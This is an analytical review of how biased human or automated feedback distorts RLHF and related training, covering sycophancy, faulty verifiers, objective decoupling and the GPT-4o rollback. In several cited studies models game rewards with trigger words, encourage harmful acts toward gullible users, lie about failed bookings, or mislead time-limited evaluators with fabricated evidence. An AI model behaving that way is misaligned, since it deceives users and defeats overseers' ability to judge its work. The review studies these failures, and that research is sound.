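Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard preference model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning a comparison with another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from a small regularisation term that does not affect the order. A higher score means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank responses in the same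 order as their actual shares of wins.

Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value an answer at 0.5 with the grant information and 0.6 without it. The other 20% value it at 1.0 with the information and 0.1 without. Average utility is higher with the information (0.6) than without it (0.5), but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the model learns to leave it out.

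Each comparison records which answer a user prefers but not how strongly. If the low-income users had valued the two answers at 0.7 and 0.6, the comparisons would have been the same, but leaving the information out would have had the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Regression on numerical ratings can recover it if the ratings measure utility on a common scale.

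The Borda ranking can also differ from the majority's choice. In this example, the group of 60% and the group of 40% look the same to the model:

| Response | Utility to 60% of users | Utility to 40% of users | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 70% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 20% |

Response A has the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to either alternative. The model still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C. A would come first if C, which is nobody's favorite, were removed. Annotators can exploit this. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, only 40% would appear to prefer B to C, and A would win.

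The Borda ranking agrees with average utility when hidden context disturbs every response in the same random way. Tiredness that makes a rater equally erratic about all responses is therefore harmless in the long run, but tiredness that makes a rater favour flattery can distort the ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the problem on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The figure was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

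They then trained two kinds of model that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one kind, the visible inputs explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model learned from each set of labels separately, but 53% when it learned from both. Developers can treat such a drop as a sign of hidden context, but they can't tell from it whether any annotator is wrong. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut the 25% figure to 20% with one kind of model and 13% with the other.

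Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for hidden context in the rater's condition. They suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of comparisons come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ(x), the overall probability rises by f × δ(x). With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% chance becomes 53%, however many raters there are. Shared working conditions make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

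These numbers are illustrative. The paper offers a hypothesis and a method but reports no data. The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and others neutral, and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model. A positive result would show that the measures detect differences in style, but not that the raters' condition caused them. Showing that would take controlled experiments or records of what each rater saw and when, and such records are usually private. Most existing evidence of strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and little comes from people who compare responses.

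### Contested topics

One objection to Ghasemi and Crowley's example is that some political questions may have no true reward. There is an answer to whether a tax cut raised employment, even if it is hard to find, but the answer to whether higher employment is worth more inequality may depend on a person's values. If it does, R* is undefined for that question, and calling an evaluator biased would mean only that someone disagrees with the evaluator.

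A developer can avoid this by choosing a standard, such as reporting the evidence accurately and stating each side fairly. By that standard, an evaluator that favours answers echoing the user's opinions is biased, but a developer who chose user satisfaction instead might find the same evaluator reliable.

Despite this objection, theorems about learning from biased scores hold for any fixed R* that meets their assumptions, and they describe how much of that chosen quantity the agent loses. The results on flipped labels assume that a correct label exists, so they apply to the employment question but not to the one about inequality. The Borda theorem doesn't require a shared true reward, because it concerns only how often people choose each response. However, the claim that the model departs from average utility requires the extra assumption that one person's utility can be added to another's.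 Researchers could also measure a shift in a rater's state without knowing the right answers, by comparing the same person's choices when rested and when exhausted, but they would still have to decide which choices should count.

The objection is more serious for Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed remedy, which is to check evaluators occasionally against verified truth. Their earlier paper lists safety constraints, physical constants and logical facts as suitable checks. Arithmetic and code are easy to check this way, but a question of political values may have no verified truth to check against. Politics is their main example of a topic on which evaluators can't be trusted.

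## How biased feedback redirects learning

An algorithm that learns well from honest feedback will also learn the bias in biased feedback, so a better algorithm does not remove the harm. Ghasemi and Crowley use the term "objective decoupling" for the result, in which the agent learns to do what the evaluators reward and keeps losing true reward however long it trains. Whether this happens depends on how the evaluators' scores are combined and on the contexts in which a worse action gets the higher combined score.

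### Objective decoupling

In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley prove the result for a fixed set of actions with no contexts. Let a* be the action with the highest true reward and a_soc the action with the highest average score once the agent has combined the evaluators' feedback. Suppose these are different actions, that a_soc is worth Δ less than a* in true reward, and that its average score beats every other action's by at least δ. The proof then has four steps:

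1. The agent sees only scores, so a standard bandit algorithm guarantees low regret in scores, at most of order √(T log T) over T rounds.
2. Each round in which the agent picks anything other than a_soc costs it at least δ in score. The number of such rounds is therefore at most the score regret divided by δ.
3. In all the other rounds, which are nearly all of them when T is large, the agent picks a_soc.
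4. Each of those rounds loses Δ of true reward, so true regret is at least ΔT minus a term of order √(T log T).

Suppose a flattering response is worth 0.5 but scores 0.9, an accurate one is worth 0.8 and scores 0.8, and the agent's score regret is √T. The score gap δ is 0.1 and the true reward gap Δ is 0.3. After 10,000 rounds the score regret is 100, so the agent has given the accurate response at most 1,000 times and has lost at least 2,700 in true reward. After a million rounds it has given the accurate response at most 10,000 times and has lost at least 297,000. An agent that ignored the feedback and chose between the two responses at random would have lost about 150,000.

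The size of δ determines how soon the bound takes effect. If the flattering response scored only 0.001 higher, the same calculation would not guarantee any loss until after a million rounds, because the agent could choose the accurate response in all of those rounds while giving up little score. If the two scores were equal, the proof would not apply.

In their conclusion, Ghasemi and Crowley call decoupling a structural inevitability for standard agents that learn from social feedback. The proposition supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that the combined scores favour the wrong action. Evaluators can be heavily biased without this being true, as when every grader on a panel is equally harsh.

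The proof also assumes that each action's average score stays fixed, so the proposition does not cover sycophantic evaluators whose bias depends on the agent's policy. Suppose again that the bias towards a response equals half the probability that the agent gives that response, and that the agent gives the accurate response with probability p. The average scores are 0.8 + 0.5p for the accurate response and 1.0 − 0.5p for the flattering one, so the accurate response scores higher whenever p is above 0.2. With the same evaluators, an agent that starts above 0.2 would tend to become more accurate, and one that starts below it would tend towards flattery.

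### Bias in some contexts only

The first version of the later paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, extends the argument to contexts. If the combined scores favour an action that is worse by Δ in a share μ of rounds, and the agent learns to follow them there, it loses about μΔ of reward per round on average. Ghasemi and Crowley call this contextual objective decoupling. With Δ = 0.3 and bias on a tenth of prompts, the agent loses about 3,000 over 100,000 rounds. Its average performance still looks good because it answers the other nine tenths correctly.

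The conclusion is sound, but the theorem's condition for when it applies is not. That condition adds up the evaluators' biases on a worse action and compares the sum with the true gap. It contains no term for bias on the truly best action. Both features cause errors:

- Suppose ten evaluators each overrate the worse action by 0.05 and the true gap is 0.3. The biases sum to 0.5, which exceeds the gap. But the agent learns from the mean or median, which rises by only 0.05, so the better action still leads.
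- Suppose every evaluator adds 0.4 to both actions. The condition again predicts decoupling, although the ranking has not changed.
- Suppose every evaluator scores the worse action honestly and takes 0.4 off the best one. The sum of biases on the worse action is zero, so the condition does not hold, yet the agent learns the wrong action.

For a mean, the correct condition is that some worse action's average bias exceeds the best action's by more than the true gap between them. A median has no such formula because it depends on how the biased scores are distributed, so the agent's designer would have to compare the medians directly. A later version of the paper replaces this theorem with a claim about every algorithm that uses only feedback.

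Contextual decoupling also requires an agent that can tell biased contexts from unbiased ones. Suppose the flattering response scores 0.9 in the 30% of contexts that are biased and 0.5 in the rest, but the agent's model treats all contexts alike. The agent learns an average score of 0.62, below the accurate response's 0.8, and chooses correctly everywhere. If the biased share rises to 80%, the average becomes 0.82 and the agent chooses wrongly everywhere. A more flexible model would choose wrongly only in the biased contexts, which would reduce errors in the second case but introduce them in the first.

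### A panel of ten evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley test their ideas on a panel of ten evaluators that they designed to defeat simple aggregation. Two evaluators report the true reward, R. Three report R in one half of the contexts and 1 − R in the other half. The remaining five give every action about 1.0. The paper describes the mean, the median and the majority vote of this panel as adversarial by construction.

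It is easy to check this claim with the noise left out, assuming that the three inverters share the same half. In that half the mean score is

(2R + 3(1 − R) + 5) / 10 = 0.8 − 0.1R.

It falls as the true reward rises, so the mean ranks every pair of actions in the wrong order. The median of ten scores is the average of the fifth and sixth. The five yes-men occupy the top five places, and the fifth-lowest score is whichever is larger of R and 1 − R, so the median is

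(max(R, 1 − R) + 1) / 2.

In the other half, five evaluators report R and five report 1.0, so the mean and the median are both 0.5 + 0.5R.

| True reward | Mean, inverted half | Median, inverted half | Mean and median, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The claim therefore holds for the mean in only half of the contexts. It holds only partly for the median, which in the inverted half favours the action furthest from 0.5. There, the median correctly ranks 0.9 above 0.4, wrongly ranks 0.1 above 0.4, and cannot separate 0.9 from 0.1.

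The experiment gives the agent five actions. If their true rewards were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best would be worth 0.83 on average and the worst 0.17. In the inverted half, an agent that followed the mean would always pick the worst action and lose an average of 0.67 per round compared with the best action. An agent that followed the median would pick the best and worst actions half the time each and lose 0.33, the same as choosing at random and half the loss from following the mean.

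The reversal occurs because three inverters outnumber two honest evaluators, not because of the five yes-men. Without the yes-men, the mean would be 0.6 − 0.2R, which is still reversed, and the median would be 1 − R, which is worse than before. If two honest evaluators replaced two of the yes-men, the mean would be 0.6 + 0.1R and would rank correctly, although 60% of the panel would still be biased. The paper's figure of 80% adversarial evaluators is therefore a poor guide to how hard the problem is.

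In the simulation, regret passed 1,900 for an agent using the median and levelled off near 100 for the paper's own trust-learning method. Ghasemi and Crowley also found that the median did worse than the mean, contrary to what the calculation suggests. The calculation leaves out noise and exploration and treats each context separately, whereas the simulated agent fits one linear model per action across both halves. The mean score rises by 0.5 for each unit of true reward in one half and falls by 0.1 in the other, so a model with one slope for both may learn a ranking that is right more often than the mean itself. This could explain why the mean did comparatively well, but Ghasemi and Crowley do not test it, and they attribute the median's failure to a hostile majority.

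### Mean, median and Dawid–Skene with 80% biased evaluators

The earlier paper has three experiments in which 80% of evaluators are always biased in the same way. The first uses a 10-by-10 maze. The goal is worth +20, each of the four lava cells in the centre is worth −50, and every step is worth −0.1. The biased evaluators report −1 for lava and +10 for a "candy" cell that is really worth −0.1. Ghasemi and Crowley trained agents for 5,000 episodes with ten random seeds. Agents that used the mean or the median learned to seek the candy.

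In the maze, candy has a mean score of 7.98 and a median of 10. If the agent can step off the candy cell and back on, 50 visits in 100 steps earn it about 400 under the mean, far more than the single +20 at the goal. Lava scores −10.8 under the mean, so the agent still has reason to avoid it, but only −1 under the median. The false reward for candy is so large that the mean would fail even if most evaluators were unbiased. With only 20% of evaluators biased, each visit would have a mean score of 1.92, and 50 visits would still beat the goal, though the median would be safe at that share.

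The second experiment uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns true reward for moving forward. Eight of ten evaluators report the negative of its speed, as lazy raters who penalise effort might. At speed v, the mean score is roughly 0.2 − 0.6v, so standing still scores best. Across five seeds, agents trained on the mean learned to stand still. An agent using the paper's method hopped at a speed above 2.0, about as well as one trained on the true reward. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, so the result shows what the agents learned early on.

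The third experiment is a bandit problem with ten actions, ten evaluators (eight of them biased) and 5,000 rounds, repeated with 20 seeds. The Dawid–Skene method had the same linear regret as the plain mean because the biased evaluators made its initial estimate of the truth wrong. An agent that imitated the majority also failed, with an average true reward of 0.94 against 2.13 for the paper's method.

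Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the share of biased evaluators from zero to 100%. Dawid–Skene did very well at 20%, somewhat worse at 40%, and collapsed at 60%. When all ten evaluators were biased, every method failed, including their own. A method that starts from the majority would be expected to collapse between 40% and 60%. But the biased evaluators in these experiments all make the same error. Eight evaluators with unrelated biases would be less likely to outvote two who agree.

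### When a faulty checker reverses learning

Scores on a scale can be wrong by any amount, but an automatic checker for code or mathematics can only accept or reject. This makes it possible to find an exact threshold at which learning reverses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a checker with two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

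J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect checker has J = 1. One that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information, and below zero a wrong answer is more likely to earn a reward than a correct one.

The analysis concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models on such verdicts. For each prompt, the model writes several answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation σ, and makes the answers that come out above zero more likely. On average, correct answers earn J more reward than wrong ones, and therefore end up J/σ ahead after the division. If p is the probability that the model answers one given prompt wrongly, Rad and colleagues derive its rate of change as

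dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above 0 and more common if it is below 0, and at exactly 0 there is no systematic change. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. If it never produces a correct answer, there is nothing to reinforce and it cannot learn at all.

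Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J slows learning, but the model still reaches full accuracy. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That is about right when the model is wrong half the time, but the slowdown grows as the model improves, because σ also changes. If the checker makes each kind of error a quarter of the time, so that J = 0.5, and the model is wrong on 1% of attempts, then according to the equation the model improves nearly nine times more slowly than with a perfect checker. Noise can therefore lower the final accuracy on a fixed training budget.

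To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python code and added artificial errors to the checker's verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Final accuracy also depended on which type of error was more common. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct code and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong code, compared with 20.8% when no errors were added.

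The equation describes one prompt, so the J that matters is the checker's J on that prompt. An average over all prompts can hide a reversal. Suppose that on 90% of prompts an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J = 0.8. On the other 10%, it accepts 20% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, so J = −0.6. If the model starts out equally accurate on both groups, the average is

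0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.66,

which looks like a useful checker. But if the model learns each prompt separately, the equation predicts that its errors on the first group will die out while its correct answers on the second group disappear. A model that starts at 50% accuracy on both would finish near 100% on the first and near 0% on the second. Overall accuracy would rise from 50% to 90%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would think that training had gone well.

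The pooled value of J would also fall during this training, even though the evaluator did not change. By the end, nearly all the correct answers would come from the first group, where the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers, and nearly all the wrong answers would come from the second, where it accepts 80% of wrong answers. A developer who then measured J on the model's own outputs would get about 0.1 instead of 0.66.

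### Random and exploitable errors

Real models do not learn each prompt separately, and this can prevent a reversal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, its term for such checkers and judges. In one of them, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions for Qwen2.5-7B. J was −1 on each of those questions, yet accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, close to the 75.85% reached with clean rewards. This is probably because the reversed questions had nothing in common, so the model had no general way to identify them, and a method that solves the other 60% also solves them. The average J over all questions was 0.2, and because it was positive, training still favored correct answers overall. At 50% reversals the average is zero, and the model failed to learn.

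When evaluators are biased on a recognisable topic, the model can learn one behaviour for that topic and another for the rest. In the example, J = −0.6 on a tenth of prompts is dangerous if those prompts are about politics, but probably much less so if they are a random tenth.

Gupta and Joshi draw a related distinction between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format. Some systematic errors are exploitable, meaning the model can often produce the feature that earns a false reward. Their main conclusion is that the structure of the errors matters more than the error rate.

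In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training with a clean checker reached 85.6% accuracy on the first attempt. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the accepted word was instead "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A word that triggered acceptance only half the time did not harm accuracy in this way.

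The expected rewards explain these results. A model that solves 80% of problems earns 0.8 on average for an honest attempt and 1.0 for an answer with a reliable trigger, so training favours the trigger. If the trigger works only half the time, a wrong answer containing it earns 0.5 on average, and training favours honest attempts. The model must also produce the trigger by chance early in training, or there is nothing to reinforce. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate during training. If only 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger at the start, the false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. As the model adopts the trigger, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J falls to zero.

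Gupta and Joshi also found systematic errors that the model could not exploit. Faulty tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems. In another study, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

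The sign of J does not always predict the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size to Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the average J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Some of those models may already have been trained on the test problems. Several independent experiments support the contrast between random and exploitable errors, but the exact noise levels that one model can tolerate may not apply to other models.

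Some of the reviewed measurements show that error rates vary by context. One verifier that works without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Such a verifier could have a high average J while giving little or no useful signal on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

### Denoising methods under structured errors

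Some methods try to find wrong labels and remove or correct them before the agent learns from them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests one such method, RIME, on errors that follow a pattern. In these experiments, a simulated robot learns from comparisons between short recordings of its behaviour. RIME trains a reward model on the comparisons, keeps labels that roughly match the model's predictions, and reverses labels that strongly contradict them. This works best when errors are scattered, because most labels on similar comparisons are then correct and the model can learn from them what to predict.

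Li and colleagues started with correct labels and reversed 10% to 40% of them. In the uniform condition, every label had the same chance of reversal. In the other conditions, errors fell on particular comparisons:

- pairs of recordings that looked alike
- pairs that differed in how hard the robot drove its joints
- pairs on which the reward model was least certain, called margin noise
- pairs that scored high on a mixture of these criteria

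They also tried an adversarial version aimed directly at RIME's test for bad labels. There were three robots and five runs per condition.

At a 10% error rate, patterned errors gave a lower final return than uniform ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. At 40%, they did so in 16 of 24, partly because uniform errors at that rate also severely reduced performance on two of the robots. The largest effects were on HalfCheetah, a running robot. At a 40% error rate, its return was 309 with uniform errors, 2 with margin noise, and 0.04 when the errors fell on similar pairs about which the model was also uncertain. RIME is designed to detect labels that conflict with a confident prediction, but these errors fell where no prediction was confident.

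The pattern was not consistent across robots. On Walker, a two-legged robot, 10% margin noise gave a return of 918, compared with 848 for uniform noise. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. For example, uniform noise at 10% on the four-legged Quadruped gave an average return of 575 with a standard deviation of 270.

Li and colleagues also report that methods with no denoising often beat RIME. They compared RIME with three such methods, and it was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. Only the HalfCheetah result therefore suggests that denoising hurt RIME. On the other two robots, RIME came first more often than expected by chance.

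Patterned errors can also be much less harmful than uniform ones. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small vision-language model acting as the judge got 45.8% of comparisons wrong. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform errors at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the judge's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where the choice hardly mattered. Patterned errors are harmful when they fall on comparisons that determine what the agent does.

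### Stable training on the wrong objective

The signs of trouble that developers usually watch for in training, such as a rising loss or unstable updates, measure how well the agent fits its feedback, so they can look normal while true performance falls. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) examine such cases in *Stable but Wrong* and prove in a simple model that a persistent bias can move the point where learning settles. For example, suppose the true reward is −(θ − 10)², which is highest at θ = 10, and the feedback adds a bias of 4θ. Training then converges smoothly to θ = 12.

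Zhang and colleagues tested static bias, which does not depend on the learner's current state, and dynamic bias, which does. Their reinforcement learning experiments again used Hopper, this time for 1.75 million steps with five seeds. The robot first learned from its true reward. They then added either a fixed error to the reward (static) or a continuing disturbance to the agent's estimates of which actions were better than expected (dynamic). In both cases the true return fell, while the size of the policy updates stayed above zero and the updates did not diverge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove convergence, so the runs show that the agent kept learning in the wrong direction but not that it reached a stable end point. The dynamic version is also a less direct model of a biased evaluator, because it alters the learning algorithm's internal estimates.

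The language-model experiment is closer to context-dependent bias. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, with wrong supervision for one subset and correct supervision for the rest. Training loss fell and levelled off, while accuracy on the affected subset declined. The same happened in the dynamic version, where the model's own answers repeatedly updated the supervision. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the developer faces the same difficulty because the loss measures how closely the model matches its supervision, including the wrong part.

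In an image-classification experiment with a stronger feedback loop, half the training labels for one class changed according to the model's current prediction. When the model was right, the label became the most likely wrong class, and when it was wrong, the label matched its prediction. Loss rose briefly and then fell. Final accuracy on that class averaged between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the bias lasted, although longer exposure did not always lower accuracy further.

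Held-out data can hide the problem too if they share the bias. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been imaged from the front and every healthy patient from the back. All the labels were correct. A classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on a validation set selected in the same way, but only about 40% when the experimenters swapped the imaging directions. Similarly, if an agent is trained on feedback from biased evaluators and the same evaluators grade its final performance, the grades can keep improving in the contexts where the agent is losing true reward.

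## Evidence from language-model training

The failure the theory describes can occur in real training only if evaluators score worse answers higher, training on those scores makes the policy worse, and the damage falls mainly in certain contexts. Each condition needs separate evidence, because biased ratings alone don't show what a model will learn from them, and a model that deteriorates on every prompt has not learned a context-dependent bias. Researchers have produced all three conditions together with simulated users, but the evidence from real people is less complete.

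### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with users' false claims. They assume the usual objective, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, or base policy. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high reward, and a weaker penalty means a larger β.

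Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it does not. Training then changes the probability of endorsement by

P_trained(A = 1) − P_base(A = 1) = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr), and both Z and the covariance refer to the base policy's responses. Agreement therefore increases exactly when endorsing responses have above-average values of e^(βr). Because A has only two values, the right-hand side simplifies to

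p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the base policy's probability of endorsing the claim, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among endorsing and correcting responses.

Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the base model agrees 20% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing response 1.0 and every correction 0.5. With β = 2:

- m₁ = e² = 7.39 and m₀ = e¹ = 2.72
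- Z = 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72 = 3.65
- the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 3.65 = 0.20

The trained model agrees 40% of the time, and would agree 65% of the time with β = 4. A model that is already confident of the right answer is harder to corrupt. If the base model had agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 2 would have raised this to 2.7%.

When rewards vary within each group, β can determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Light training increases agreement because it has the higher mean reward. Once β exceeds about 0.93, the corrections that score 3 carry enough weight to push agreement below its starting rate. Conversely, if a few flattering responses score very highly, light training can reduce agreement and heavy training can increase it.

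Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices exactly, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds that they choose an endorsing response over a correcting one. This average is sensitive to rare cases in which one response almost always loses. For example, if nine tenths of the endorsing responses beat corrections 70% of the time and the rest win once in 10,000 comparisons, endorsing responses win 63% of comparisons overall but have the lower mean reward.

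In this account, annotators are biased towards answers that match the user's beliefs. They would favour one answer about a tax cut when a supporter asks and the opposite answer when an opponent asks. A developer who checked only whether annotators lean towards one side of the debate could therefore miss the bias.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This pattern is consistent with a context-dependent bias, though in some cases the reward model may have preferred the wrong answer because it didn't know the right one.

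They then had a language model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. This follows partly from the method, because selecting by a score increases whatever the score favours. The more informative finding is that gaps measured on one model's instructed responses predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. These experiments are good evidence of an effect on model behaviour that varies by prompt, but only indirect evidence about human annotators, because they examine reward models.

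The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)).

In the muscle example, λ = ½ × ln(7.39/2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. They did not test the penalty in training, although Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy with a similar one. The method leaves the original 20% in place, and developers must know which users' claims are false and be able to detect agreement reliably. A model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

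### User feedback, real and simulated

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Chatbots collect such ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later wrote, in passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that "these changes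 weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's evaluations before release did not detect the problem with the update. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. User approval was therefore part of both the training signal and the case for release, so users' taste for flattery could have influenced both.

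This is the strongest evidence from real users, because a deployed model got worse and its developer, OpenAI, partly blamed users' ratings. But the diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the release did not isolate the effect of those ratings. OpenAI also describes a general shift in the model's manner, not one limited to certain users or topics.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a more selective failure with simulated users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in four settings. In one, users tell a therapist chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or theft, and a second language model simulates their ratings. The researchers repeatedly collected a batch of conversations, then trained the chatbot towards highly rated responses and away from poorly rated ones.

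When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then limited such ratings to a fraction of users, whom they called gameable. The background text implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The result also held when the background text did not reveal that the gameable users were gullible.

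Even so small a group can change which policy earns the most reward. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement 1 and sound advice 0, and the other 98% do the opposite. A chatbot that always gives sound advice earns 0.98 on average, and one that always encourages earns 0.02. Only a chatbot that encourages the gameable users and gives everyone else sound advice earns the maximum of 1.00, though this is just 0.02 more than always giving sound advice.

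The harm from training with 2% gameable users did not show in the model's average scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which were the same as before training. This is unsurprising, since general tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped a ticket-booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

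The experiment demonstrates all three parts of the failure, but it involved no real users, and the researchers built the bias into the ratings and gave the model cues to the user's type. The GPT-4o withdrawal later supported their general warning about training on user approval, but it is not evidence that a deployed model singled out vulnerable people.

### Evaluators who cannot check the answer

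This kind of targeting is harder when paid annotators supply the feedback. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share, such as a lack of time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. One language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They rated outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. For the story questions, the researchers trained with two reward models, one general and one specific to the task. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed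 the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

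True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

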